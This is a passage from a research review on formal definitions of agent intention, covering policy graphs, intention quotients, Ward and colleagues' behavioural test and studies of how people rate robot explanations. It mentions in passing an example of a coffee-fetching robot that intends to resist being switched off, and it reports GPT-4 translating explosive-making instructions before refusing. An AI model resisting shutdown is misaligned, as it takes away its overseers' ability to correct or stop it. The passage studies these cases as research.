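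Gaps in the inferred purposes can be informative. In one run the graph showed no purpose for about 80 steps, and a closer look revealed that the agent was stuck because its partner hadn't passed it a plate. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that stood in front of finished soup holding a dish, yet had an intention to serve of only 0.505. Its partner was near the plates and might have been fetching one too, and in such situations the agent often left the serving to its partner.

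The choice of facts strongly affects how well a graph reproduces an agent's behaviour. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues checked a graph by having a second agent draw its moves from the graph's probabilities. For one agent, this copy scored nothing when the graph used the simplest description of the kitchen, but did about as well as the original when the description included the partner's position. Yet the two graphs gave similar results for how often the agent had a purpose and how often it fulfilled that purpose. A graph can therefore do well on those two measures without capturing how the agent chooses its moves.

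*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) applies the method to recorded driving. In one state, a car is travelling fast with objects ahead of it and no pedestrians or road signs nearby, and its intention to keep to its lane has a value of 0.993. Braking, accelerating and going straight would all serve this purpose, so the intention doesn't explain why the car did one and not the others. Later in the drive, the graph gives a sequence of actions for changing lanes, but the car brakes instead, which barely helps it change lanes. A purpose that the graph attributes with some confidence can therefore predict the next action poorly.

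### Wanting an outcome and finding it easy

An intention of 0.993 may also be due more to the road than to the driver, because staying in lane is easy. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, points out that the measure combines the agent's choices with the way the world responds to them. Montese therefore proposes a second number, the *potential intention*, which is the highest intention the agent could reach if it chose every action with that desire in mind.

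In the three-state example, the robot would do best from the pharmacy by always driving to the lift and always handing over the medicine. It would then succeed whenever the lift didn't get stuck, so its potential intention is 0.75, while its actual intention is 0.54. Suppose a robot in another hospital does everything right, but its lift works only 54% of the time. Its actual and potential intentions are both 0.54. The original measure gives the two robots the same score, so it can't show that only the second is pursuing the delivery as well as it can.

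Montese wants to use this to explain how agents choose between several desires at once. Suppose a self-driving car is changing lanes and brakes hard when another car cuts in. A good explanation would be that the self-driving car wanted both to change lanes and to stay safe, and gave safety priority when the two conflicted. The work is still in progress, with no experiments yet.

### "Why not the ramp?"

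Policy graphs can't properly answer contrastive questions such as "why did you not take action a′?" Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that these questions require a causal model, because counts of past behaviour aren't enough. The closest alternative is to query the graph for why the agent *would* take a′ and compare the result with the explanation for the action it took. If the new robot has never taken the ramp, the graph contains nothing about the ramp.

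Even if the robot has taken the ramp, the counts may mislead, as averages over CEMA's simulations can. If the robot takes the ramp only when the corridor is clear, and the graph's states don't record that, the graph will show every trip by the ramp arriving on time. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest having the agent try actions it has neglected, which would fix the world model by replacing the observed P(s′ | s, a) with the interventional P(s′ | do(a), s). To find out why the robot prefers the lift, someone would still have to change its circumstances and see whether its preference changes.

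### How close the agent comes to the best it could do

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, approach the problem from the side of legal responsibility. When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, they want to know whether the car was acting as though it aimed to. Their *intention quotient* places the agent's behaviour on a scale between the worst and the best possible pursuit of an outcome:

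quotient = (P(agent) − P(min)) / (P(max) − P(min))

Each P is the probability of reaching the outcome, either under the agent's own policy or under the policy that makes the outcome least or most likely. The denominator, P(max) − P(min), is the *scope of agency*. If it is small, the agent could hardly have affected the outcome, so the quotient means little.

The scope of agency handles a case that potential intention misses. If a coffee machine stands in the only corridor out of the pharmacy, a robot must pass it to leave, so its intention and potential intention to pass the machine are both 1. But once the robot has to leave, its scope of agency is 0, so we can't conclude that it likes coffee machines.

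The quotient depends on which alternatives are included. The original robot can take the lift, with a 0.855 chance of arriving on time, or the ramp, with a 0.70 chance. If staying at the pharmacy is also an option, a robot that takes the ramp has a quotient of 0.70 / 0.855, or about 0.82, so it seems to be trying quite hard to be punctual. If the lift and the ramp are the only options, its quotient is 0. Cano Córdoba and colleagues sensibly let the investigator exclude unreasonable alternatives, such as a car crawling along an empty road, but this choice can determine how hard the agent seems to be trying.

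An investigator averages the quotient over the moments before the accident, giving more weight to moments when the agent had more influence. A high average is evidence of intention, and a low one is evidence against it. If the average falls in between, or the agent had too little influence, the method generates similar scenarios, for example with a slower car or a pedestrian who is visible sooner, and includes them in the average. Cano Córdoba and colleagues report that the method separated "intentional" from "accidental" collisions in a case study.

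Side effects can score as highly as aims. Taking the lift maximises the probability that the lift doors will open, so the robot's quotient for opening the doors is 1, the same as for arriving on time. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a stricter definition for agents with perfect knowledge, under which the agent must maximise the probability of the outcome from every state. This definition still doesn't distinguish an aim from a side effect that always accompanies it.

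### Guaranteeing the outcome

A better way to separate intended outcomes from foreseen side effects is to ask what the agent would do if the outcome were going to happen anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action also been certain to produce the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but didn't intend to destroy the car.

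In the hospital robot example, as before, arriving on time has a value of 1 and the lift's extra energy use subtracts 0.1, so taking the lift has an average value of 0.755.

| What the ramp would be certain to bring as well | Value of the ramp | As good as the lift (0.755)? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | No |
| The same arrival as by the lift | 0.855 | Yes |
| The lift doors opening | 0.70 | No |
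| The lift's extra energy use | 0.60 | No |

The robot therefore took the lift in order to arrive on time, and not in order to open the doors or use energy.

Whether the robot intended the doors to open depends on which alternative we compare with calling the lift. Instead of the ramp, the alternative could be driving to the lift and waiting without calling it. If the doors were certain to open, waiting would have been just as good as calling the lift. So the robot did intend the doors to open, as a means of getting upstairs, but this doesn't explain why it preferred the lift to the ramp. Ward and colleagues welcome such results. In their example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready.

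The first of the full definition's two refinements covers agents that act for several reasons. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax bill, and would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. The definition therefore allows a group of outcomes, as long as none of them is superfluous. The same rule applies to the morning when the robot had both a deadline and an urgent request for recordings of the lift. The lift would still be better than the ramp if one of the two outcomes were guaranteed, but not if both were, so the robot intended both.

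The second refinement limits the intention to the circumstances in which the action mattered. A recommender system might earn a point whenever a user keeps watching, but it doesn't intend that outcome on nights when the user falls asleep with the app running. On the ward described earlier, both routes get the robot there on time when the corridor is clear and the lift works. By taking the lift instead of the ramp, the robot intentionally causes itself to arrive on time only on mornings when the corridor is crowded and the lift works.

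In symbols, if the agent follows policy π and could have followed π̂, it intended the outcomes Y in the settings W if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed in W at the values π would give it]

and no smaller Y or W would do. U is the agent's utility, and the expectations use the agent's own beliefs. The lift that broke at 9:45 therefore causes no difficulty, because the robot believed it was likely to arrive on time. Ward and colleagues prove that whatever an agent intends in this sense must, in the agent's own model, be something that its decision affects and that in turn affects its utility.

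### From utilities to behaviour

Nobody can look up the new robot's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues give a second, *behavioural* definition, in which an agent intends an outcome if it would change its behaviour once the outcome was certain. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always adapts optimally and departs from its default behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

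This gives a test that doesn't require finding the goal in the program. Once it learns that the ward will count the medicine as on time whichever route it takes, a robot that compares arrival times will switch to the ramp, while one that always runs the first plan in its file will stay with the lift. The definition also gives the right answer for the robot whose deadline overloads its planner. While the overload lasts, that robot will take its default route to the lift however certain its punctuality is.

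The robot must be able to recognise the guarantee, which is easier to arrange in some environments than in others. Ward and colleagues apply the definition to published experiments with CoinRun, a game in which the player runs from left to right and collects a coin. One agent had only ever seen the coin at the far right end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not by itself the reason it ran there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course to get the coin, which suggests that it intended to get it. A complete test would cover every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, but that would take far too long.

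They also tried the definition on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it said yes to the aspirin. Because the answer changed once help was coming, the first answer was, by the behavioural definition, intended to make the user seek help. In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple".

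A third case went less well. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead not have recognised what the text was about until the user named it, or that the mention of C-4 may have shifted its priorities from being helpful to avoiding harm.

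These were single conversations, so they illustrate the definition more than they test it. The C-4 case also points to a general difficulty with language models. The only way to guarantee an outcome is to write a sentence saying so, and that sentence may also affect other things.

### Structural final models

The methods above need either many observed runs or an agent that someone can experiment on. Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, ask whether data about the surroundings can reveal that an agent is acting there and what its goal is. Their framework formalises Compagno's earlier argument that intentions aren't causes.

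An *intentional intervention*, written do\*(X = f(y)), sets X according to the value y that some effect of X would have had if the agent had not stepped in, rather than to a fixed value. For example, someone turns on a heater if they find that the room will otherwise be cold, but not if they find that it will be warm anyway.

To represent this, Compagno and Zennaro make two copies of a structural causal model with the same background variables. The first describes what would have happened without the agent, and the second describes what did happen. An arrow runs from the goal variable in the first copy to X in the second. They call the pair a *structural final model*, "final" in Aristotle's sense of concerning ends. Pearl's method for counterfactuals also joins an observed world to an imagined one, but it changes the imagined world, whereas in a structural final model the agent has already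 changed the observed one.

#### Has somebody turned on the heater?

Suppose the weather and a heater both affect the temperature of a room, and neither affects the other. If no agent controls the heater and it switches on and off at random, it will be on equally often in warm and cold weather. If somebody who dislikes the cold controls it, it will be on mostly in cold weather. This association arises because the person responds to the temperature the room would have without the heater, which depends on the weather, and no arrow in the original model accounts for it.

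In the simulation, the weather is bad half the time and the unattended heater is on half the time. The agent turns the heater on if the room would otherwise be cold, and off if not. The heater is therefore on in half the cases of bad weather and never in good weather. A standard statistical test on 10,000 samples found this association, but found none in data without the agent.

In a quarter of all cases, the simulated agent leaves the room cold by turning off a heater that would have kept it warm. This happens in bad weather when the heater, left alone, would have happened to be on. The agent sees that no heating is needed and turns it off. This doesn't invalidate the test, because the framework doesn't require agents to choose well, but a sensible rule would also take into account what the heater was already doing.

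Compagno and Zennaro prove that the method works for a *simple collider*, in which separate causes share one effect and the agent controls one of the causes to influence the effect. The investigator has to be sure of the original model, because an unexpected association could also mean that the model lacks an arrow. An agent can also be present without producing an unexpected association, as when someone switches the heater at random or sets it exactly as it would have been anyway.

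#### What do people smoke for?

The second example returns to the smoker whose habit causes both pleasure and lung damage. The investigator now knows that an agent is choosing to smoke and wants to know which effect it is choosing for. To find out, the investigator intervenes on each effect in turn and lets the agent respond. In the simulation, the agent smokes if the pleasure would be above a certain level, which happens about 60% of the time according to the published equations. The agent smokes just as often when the lung damage is removed, but never smokes when the pleasure is removed.

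The result holds for a *simple fork*, in which one action has several separate effects. With more effects, the investigator may have to try every combination, and Compagno and Zennaro leave the search for a quicker method, or one that needs no experiments, to later work. For the robot, the procedure is much like the test Ward and colleagues propose, since the investigator would fix the arrival, then the energy use, and see which of them changes the route.

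#### What the agent has to know

These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the agent knows the true causal structure of the system it acts on. In practice the assumption is even stronger, because the agent responds to the temperature the room really would have had. The current framework does not cover an agent that misjudges this temperature.

The second assumption is that the agent acts much faster than the background changes, so both copies of the model can use the same weather. If the room could warm up by itself while someone was walking to the heater, the model would have to include time.

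Neither assumption suits the hospital robot very well. It doesn't know whether the ramp would make it late this morning, only that the chance is 30%. If the lift has broken but its light is still on, the robot acts on a false belief, which the model can't represent. Trolleys can also fill the corridor while the robot is on its way. Compagno and Zennaro say that future work could relax the assumption about knowledge.

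### Intention as an ordinary variable

Compagno and Zennaro consider three alternatives that add a variable for the agent's intention to the original causal model, and reject each.

| Where the intention goes | For the heater | Their objection |
|---|---|---|
| Among the background factors | Make the heater come on as often as the weather is bad | Nothing connects the heater to the weather on a given day |
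| Among the modelled variables | Temperature → intention → heater → temperature | The arrows form a loop |
| At successive times | Earlier temperature → intention → later heater | The investigator needs repeated measurements |

They also object that a variable for the intention turns the agent into one more mechanism, so the model no longer distinguishes what the system does by itself from what an agent does to it. Their own approach meets all seven of their requirements, which is to be expected because they chose them.

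The loop disappears when the agent has a forward model, because the agent then responds to a predicted effect rather than the actual one. In a structural final model, the copy without the agent serves as that prediction. Unlike the copy, a stored prediction can be wrong, and a programmer can change it to see what the robot does.

Compagno and Zennaro's second row includes the models that Ward and colleagues use, but the circularity objection doesn't apply to them. These models have variables for decisions and utilities, and by definition contain no loops. The agent considers its future utility when it chooses a policy, but no arrow runs from the utility back to the decision.

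When an investigator can inspect an agent's program, it is therefore better to represent the prediction as an ordinary variable. Structural final models are more useful when the investigator has a well-tested model of the surroundings but can't look inside the agent, or isn't sure there is an agent.

### Agents without a world model

A robot that learned by a model-free method was not trained to predict what its actions lead to. Researchers disagree about whether such an agent can intend anything.

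The case against starts from Hal Ashton's requirements for a legal definition of intent suited to algorithms, under which an agent can intend a result only if it foresees that its action may cause it. If the robot chooses actions from a table of Q-values, it takes the lift because the lift has the higher value. Yau and colleagues proved that such values alone do not always determine which outcome the agent was heading for.

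Cano Córdoba and colleagues take the opposite view. They define an intention as the state of the world that an agent plans towards, and say that agents trained by reinforcement learning plan implicitly. Ward and colleagues need no view about what is inside the agent, since their behavioural definition depends only on whether it adapts. But their theorem covers agents that adapt well to every change, and they cite a proof that the behaviour of such an agent reveals a causal model of its environment. So an agent that fully met their conditions would have learned a world model in some form, whether or not its designers intended it to.

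The behavioural test gives different answers for the table of Q-values, depending on what counts as the agent. If the ward starts to accept every delivery as punctual, the finished table doesn't adapt and still sends the robot to the lift. If the robot goes on learning, it adapts by switching to the ramp, because the value of the ramp rises to 1 and the value of the lift only to 0.9. Punctuality seems to explain why training produced this table, but it doesn't seem to be a purpose of the table itself.

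A neural network, by contrast, can learn more than its designers asked for. The Sokoban player formed plans that guided its moves even though its training was model-free. The training method alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent can intend something. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network or test how it responds to changes it has not met before.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues grant that attributing intentions to an opaque agent may not be strictly correct, but defend it as useful. That is a fair defence if the nurse only wants to know where the robot will go next, but it isn't enough for a court that has to decide whether a car meant to hit someone.

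### Goals that fit everything

A more general objection is that almost any behaviour fits some goal. Whatever a robot does, one can say that its goal was to do exactly that. Even a robot that has broken down in a corridor would count as perfectly pursuing the goal of staying where it is.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition may cover "a very broad range of systems", since it applies to anything that adapts. A thermostat would pass the heater test, because it also makes the heating depend on the weather, through the room's temperature. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that with a low enough threshold and enough desires, a policy graph can explain everything an agent does, but the explanations will often be wrong.

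In their results, an agent that pressed buttons at random seemed to fulfil its purposes reliably, because in a few states random moves were quite likely to reach what someone would consider a goal. But it was in those states less than 0.1% of the time. A purpose that explains so little of an agent's behaviour is probably a coincidence.

An investigator can guard against the objection by naming the candidate goals in advance, testing them on runs that were not used to choose them, and ignoring outcomes the agent could hardly have affected. More than one goal can still fit the same behaviour. If every delivery has been urgent, "arrive on time" and "ride in the lift" both predict that the new robot will take the lift. The investigator can tell the two apart by giving the robot a delivery with no deadline, or by guaranteeing that it will also arrive on time if it takes the ramp.

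Each experiment rules out some goals and leaves others. If a robot passes both tests, its goal might be to arrive on time or to avoid nurses' complaints about late medicine. Both goals predict the same behaviour until someone tests a late delivery that brings no complaint.

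## What people gain from explanations by purpose, cause and counterfactual

When the robot tells the nurse, "I took the lift in order to arrive on time", she may like the answer, trust the robot more, get better at predicting what it will do, or notice its mistakes sooner. An explanation can have some of these effects without the others. A false explanation can please her and increase her trust about as easily as a true one, but it is a poor guide to what the robot will do next.

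### Fourteen clips of a blue car

Gyevnar and colleagues compared explanations by purpose, cause and counterfactual in one experiment. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, each with a blue car whose behaviour needed explaining. In one, the car turns right past a building that blocks its view, then stops for two pedestrians. In another, a ball rolls out from behind a truck, the car brakes hard, and a child appears.

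First, 54 people wrote explanations. Each watched seven of the clips, learned where the blue car was heading, and responded to four prompts about each clip. The examples below are about the car that stopped for pedestrians and include average quality ratings out of 5.

| Prompt | What the writer had to do | A well-rated answer | A badly rated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleological | Explain why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal | To obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe (4.8) | It just followed the directions (2.06) |
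| Mechanistic | Explain how the scene influenced the car | The waiting pedestrians and the sharp turn made it slow down (4.78) | The zebra crossing influenced it a bit (2.0) |
| Counterfactual | Describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently | With no pedestrians, it could have sped up at once (4.33) | It could have kept going and maybe hit them (2.13) |
| Descriptive | Describe what the car did | Not rated | Not rated |

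Then 382 other people rated the answers to the first three prompts. Each watched one clip and judged 13 explanations of it, without learning the car's destination. The resulting public dataset, HEADD, has 1,347 usable answers, 986 of them rated by five to seven people each.

"Quality" is the average of three ratings: how satisfying, how complete and how detailed the explanation seemed. The next table shows how much higher the teleological and mechanistic prompts scored than the counterfactual one, with 95% confidence intervals.

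| Prompt | Quality | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Teleological | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) |
| Mechanistic | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) |

The differences in quality are statistically solid but small. Ratings of answers to the same prompt about the same clip could range from about 2 to nearly 5, so how well someone wrote mattered far more than which prompt they had. The "trust" question asked raters whether the explanation helped them judge when to trust the car and when not to, so it recorded their opinion of their own judgement, which the experiment didn't test.

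The teleological prompt also did no better than the mechanistic one. The evidence for explaining by purpose therefore comes from a second analysis. Raters had scored how much each explanation dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions, and this score predicted quality and trust better than anything else they scored. This was true even among answers to the mechanistic and counterfactual prompts.

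This is weaker evidence than a difference between prompts would have been. Each rater gave both scores, so a rater who liked an explanation may have scored it higher on both. The raters also didn't know where the car was going, which made any mention of its goal more informative to them than it would be to a passenger.

There is better evidence that people naturally explain things by their purpose. Even when the prompt asked only for a description, 38% of the answers contained phrases such as "to let" or "in order to". People also combined at least two modes of explanation in 73% of the rated answers.

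### Human drivers and machine drivers

The instructions called the blue car a "self-driving car" for half the writers and a "car" for the other half. The label had no detectable effect on how much the explanations dealt with purposes or on how highly people rated them. For both measures, a Bayesian comparison favoured "no difference" by about 50 to 1.

However, only the writers saw different labels, while the raters all answered questions about a self-driving car. So people write about a machine's purposes as readily as a human driver's, but the experiment didn't test whether readers would judge the same sentence differently if they thought a person was driving.

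Kaptein (2020), in *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, found something similar with emotions. People watched films of either a robot or a human actor coping with a distressing situation, and explained the behaviour in their own words. They mentioned emotions in both cases, though very slightly less often for the robot.

### Changing the scene or changing the car

The counterfactual prompt was about changes to the scene, which leads to answers like "if nobody had been crossing, the car would have driven on". It did not cover what would have happened if the car had acted differently, though counterfactuals of that kind, such as "it would have hit them", reveal a purpose. The teleological prompt did invite them, through the question of why the car took these actions "over different actions". The experiment therefore partly compared one kind of counterfactual with another.

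The ratings also didn't fit the counterfactual task well, because raters judged how well each answer explained why the car behaved as it did, while the counterfactual writers had been describing how to make it behave differently. Some writers struggled to think of any change, especially for a car slowing down before a sharp bend. The results suggest that people are slightly less satisfied with a list of changes to the scene than with an answer to "why?" or "how?", but they don't show that people dislike counterfactuals in general.

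The example answers give no support to the idea that people would have preferred counterfactuals about the car's own action. Some writers ignored the instructions and supplied this kind. One wrote, "It could have kept going and maybe hit them," which scored badly. A similar answer, that not waiting could have caused an accident, scored 3, well below the 4.33 for the answer that imagined no pedestrians. These examples prove little, because the researchers chose them to illustrate a range of ratings. Anyone could test the idea by sorting the counterfactual answers in HEADD according to what they change.

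### A program with one threshold

Earlier studies found that people like counterfactual explanations more than mechanistic ones. Gyevnar and colleagues describe an experiment by Celar and Byrne in which a program decides whether someone has drunk too much to drive. Some participants read a counterfactual explanation, that the person would have been under the limit with 3 units of alcohol. Others read a causal explanation, that drinking 5 units had put the person over the limit, and others got no explanation. Participants found the counterfactual explanation more satisfying than the causal one. Similar studies have also found that counterfactuals make people better at predicting what the system will decide.

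The program in this experiment compares a number with a threshold. Anyone who has seen the decision already knows that 5 units is too many, so the causal statement adds almost nothing. The counterfactual also gives the outcome for 3 units, so the reader can work out that the threshold lies between 3 and 5. By contrast, nearly everyone knows that cars stop for pedestrians, so they learn little from being told that this car would otherwise have driven on.

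Another difference is that the alcohol program has no evident goal of its own, so a purpose wasn't really a competing explanation. Its counterfactual was also a short sentence about one number, while the driving counterfactuals were free text averaging about 25 words. Extra length improved the ratings of the driving counterfactuals less than it did for responses to the other two prompts.

If this is right, a counterfactual is most useful when it shows a reader a point she couldn't have guessed at which the agent's decision would change. "I would have taken the ramp if I had been less than 74% sure of the lift" should therefore help the nurse more than "I would have taken the ramp if the lift had been on fire".

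### Goals, beliefs or both

Research on BDI agents began by comparing explanations that cite the agent's goal with those that cite its belief. In *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer asked 20 trainees which of four algorithms gave the most useful explanations. Kaptein summarises three early trials, two about firefighting and one about cooking, in which people who knew the subject preferred goals and people who didn't preferred beliefs.

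In Kaptein's own trial, at a camp for children with diabetes, a small humanoid robot described nine things it had done to help a fictional boy called Jimmy. It offered two explanations for each action, one giving a belief and the other a goal. For example, it had told Jimmy to take dextrose when his blood sugar was too low. The belief was that Jimmy didn't yet know how to correct his blood sugar, and the goal was to teach him to cope with such episodes. The 19 children typically chose the goal for six of the nine actions, and the 19 parents for seven. Both groups clearly favoured goals, but the difference between children and parents was only just significant (p = 0.042).

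Participants in that trial had to pick one or the other. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations*, Kopecka, Such and Luck included explanations that gave both. They showed 468 people in the UK 28 actions by a household robot, each with one explanation, and asked how useful the explanation was on a scale from 1 to 7. When the robot had prepared a meal, for example, the belief given was that a usual mealtime was near. Each person rated seven explanations of each type, so the highest possible total for a type was 49.

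| Explanation | Median total |
|---|---|
| Goal and belief | 42 |
| Belief | 38 |
| Goal | 36 |
| The action restated | 20 |

For 64% of participants, the combination came first or tied for first. Scores for beliefs and goals did not differ significantly until the researchers subtracted each participant's score for the restatements, which put beliefs slightly ahead.

That adjustment was sensible because people with a more positive attitude to the robot rated every type of explanation higher, even one that only restated the action. Usefulness ratings therefore partly measure how much someone likes the robot.

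It makes sense that people prefer explanations that give both a goal and a belief, since a goal explains a choice only together with a belief. When people already know one, they only need to be told the other, which may be why the early trials disagreed.

### The bus ticket

A BDI agent can also cite a valuing, such as preferring the lift to the ramp. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine that a phone assistant called SAM had unexpectedly bought them a bus ticket home. They then read five explanations, which combined four ingredients in different ways:

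- **Beliefs:** no bicycle was available, but money was.
- **A valuing:** the bus was quicker than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user.
- **A desire:** SAM wanted to allow the user to catch the bus.
- **A link:** SAM had to buy a ticket in order to allow the user to go by bus.

People ranked the explanation with beliefs and the valuing first. Including the valuing made the odds that people would prefer an explanation about 11 times as high, compared with 2.3 times for beliefs and 1.7 times for the desire. Including the link cut the odds by more than two-thirds. The separate effect of each ingredient is uncertain, because these figures come from five explanations of one event, and the only one with a link was also the longest.

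This result is consistent with purposes being useful in explanations, even though the link is the ingredient that contains "in order to". The link's purpose is trivial, because anyone can guess that SAM bought a bus ticket so that the user could take the bus. The valuing gives the purpose the user would want to know, getting home quickly, and shows that the bus served it better than walking. For the hospital robot, the equivalent would be "the lift was more likely to get me there on time, and being on time mattered most", which is teleological in content though not in grammar.

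This also casts doubt on trials that compare "goals" with another kind of explanation, because people who reject one goal, such as "to take the lift", may still accept another, such as "to arrive on time".

### When a full explanation did worse than none

In the Winikoff trial of 2026, one group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones, and a third read none. They judged a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. The analysis covered 104 people and excluded 27 others because their short and long answers about trust disagreed, which is slightly worrying because the study was about trust.

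People who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who read full ones. On a five-point scale, the median scores were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. The group with no explanations fell in between, at 3.33 and 3.5, and didn't differ significantly from either. The trial therefore gives a reason to prefer short explanations to long ones, but little reason to expect explanations to raise trust.

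In two of the six situations, people who read the full explanation were *less* confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. Winikoff also says that full explanations reduced trust, but the difference in trust wasn't significant. In one of the two situations, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and its full explanation included both "I want to cook pancakes" and "I want to make pancakes". Winikoff suspects that overly long or complex explanations lower people's confidence, and this kind of repetition might well make a robot seem confused.

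At the end, participants saw both versions for every situation and said which they preferred. They favoured the contrastive version in two situations and the full one in two, with no clear preference in the others. Where they favoured the full version, the contrastive one had answered the wrong question. The pancake robot said only "because I have a spatula", which explains why it didn't toss the pancake in the air but leaves out that the first side was ready. The drone flew to a charging station because its battery was low, but its contrastive explanation was given as if people had asked why it hadn't *started charging*. It replied that it wasn't at the station yet and didn't mention the battery.

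Kaptein found that children followed a virtual robot's suggestions less often when it explained them. For two and a half to three months, 48 children with diabetes used an app in which the robot suggested activities, such as a quiz. The app switched each child between explanations in terms of goals, explanations with emotional wording ("It would make me happy if you learn...") and no explanations. The children followed 23% of the suggestions without an explanation, 7% of those with a goal and 11% of those with emotional wording.

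The comparison of suggestions covered only 15 children. The overall difference was significant (p = 0.037), but neither style differed significantly from no explanation after correction for multiple tests. An additional test that pooled the two styles did find a difference (p = 0.011). Kaptein suggests that the children may not have read the longer text, may have become stubborn, or may have decided that they already knew what the activity would teach them. In that last case, the explanation helped them choose something more useful, so whether children follow a suggestion is not a reliable measure of how good its explanation is.

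### Liking, trust, prediction and spotting mistakes

These trials mostly measured how much participants liked the explanations and trusted the systems, and the two did not always rise together. Winikoff's participants trusted the systems more after contrastive explanations but did not rate the explanations' quality any higher. Winikoff cites a similar mismatch in work by Amitai and colleagues on learned agents. In the StarCraft II trial, participants' predictions and satisfaction improved, but their trust did not.

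Correct prediction is a better test of an explanation than satisfaction because it is harder to fake. Gyevnar and colleagues did not measure prediction, and they say it remains open whether teleological explanations help people predict what a car will do. The best evidence they cite on prediction comes from counterfactual explanations of simple systems, and there is little reason to assume that it carries over to a car in traffic.

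A study can test whether explanations help people detect an agent's errors only if the agent makes some. In all six of Winikoff's situations the system acted sensibly, so more confidence was always the right response, but on a ward it would often be wrong. An experiment by Omeiza and colleagues, which Winikoff also describes, comes closer to such a test. People who read contrastive explanations of a self-driving car understood it no better than people who read ordinary "why" explanations, but they were better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

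The agent's belief is probably the part of an explanation that would help the nurse catch a mistake. Suppose she knows that the lift broke at 9:45. "I took the lift in order to arrive on time" would sound fine to her, but "I believed the lift was working" would let her see at once what went wrong. She might prefer a short explanation that omits beliefs and miss the error as a result.

### Would people notice a false explanation?

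None of these trials shows that the explanations people prefer are also more faithful, because none varied faithfulness. The writers in the driving experiment explained animations without knowing how any program had made the car's decisions, and SAM was imaginary. In the trials with goal trees, goals and beliefs came from the same tree, so a preference between them doesn't show which had more influence on a choice.

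Kaptein's diabetes app could explain a suggested activity to a child by citing a goal that the activity served but that had not led to the suggestion. An activity often served many learning goals, and mentioning all of them would have taken too long, so the program picked one at random. Explaining Larry's trip to the barber by choosing at random between the haircut and the cream soda would carry the same risk.

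Deriving an explanation directly from the agent's reasoning is safer, but people may not like the result. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues note that this approach needs nothing beyond the agent's own model, but list the uncertain quality of the explanations as a possible drawback. Explanations that people like too much carry the opposite risk. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that after an accident, a company could use phrases such as "the car wanted to" to direct attention away from the people who designed the car.

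Ratings can't be expected to reveal an unfaithful explanation. If one nurse met the robot that compares arrival times and another met the first-plan robot, both would see the same trip and could hear the same sentence, so they would have no basis for rating the explanations differently.

A researcher could instead ask each nurse which way her robot will go on a delivery with no deadline. Both will probably say the ramp, but the nurse who believed the false explanation will be wrong.
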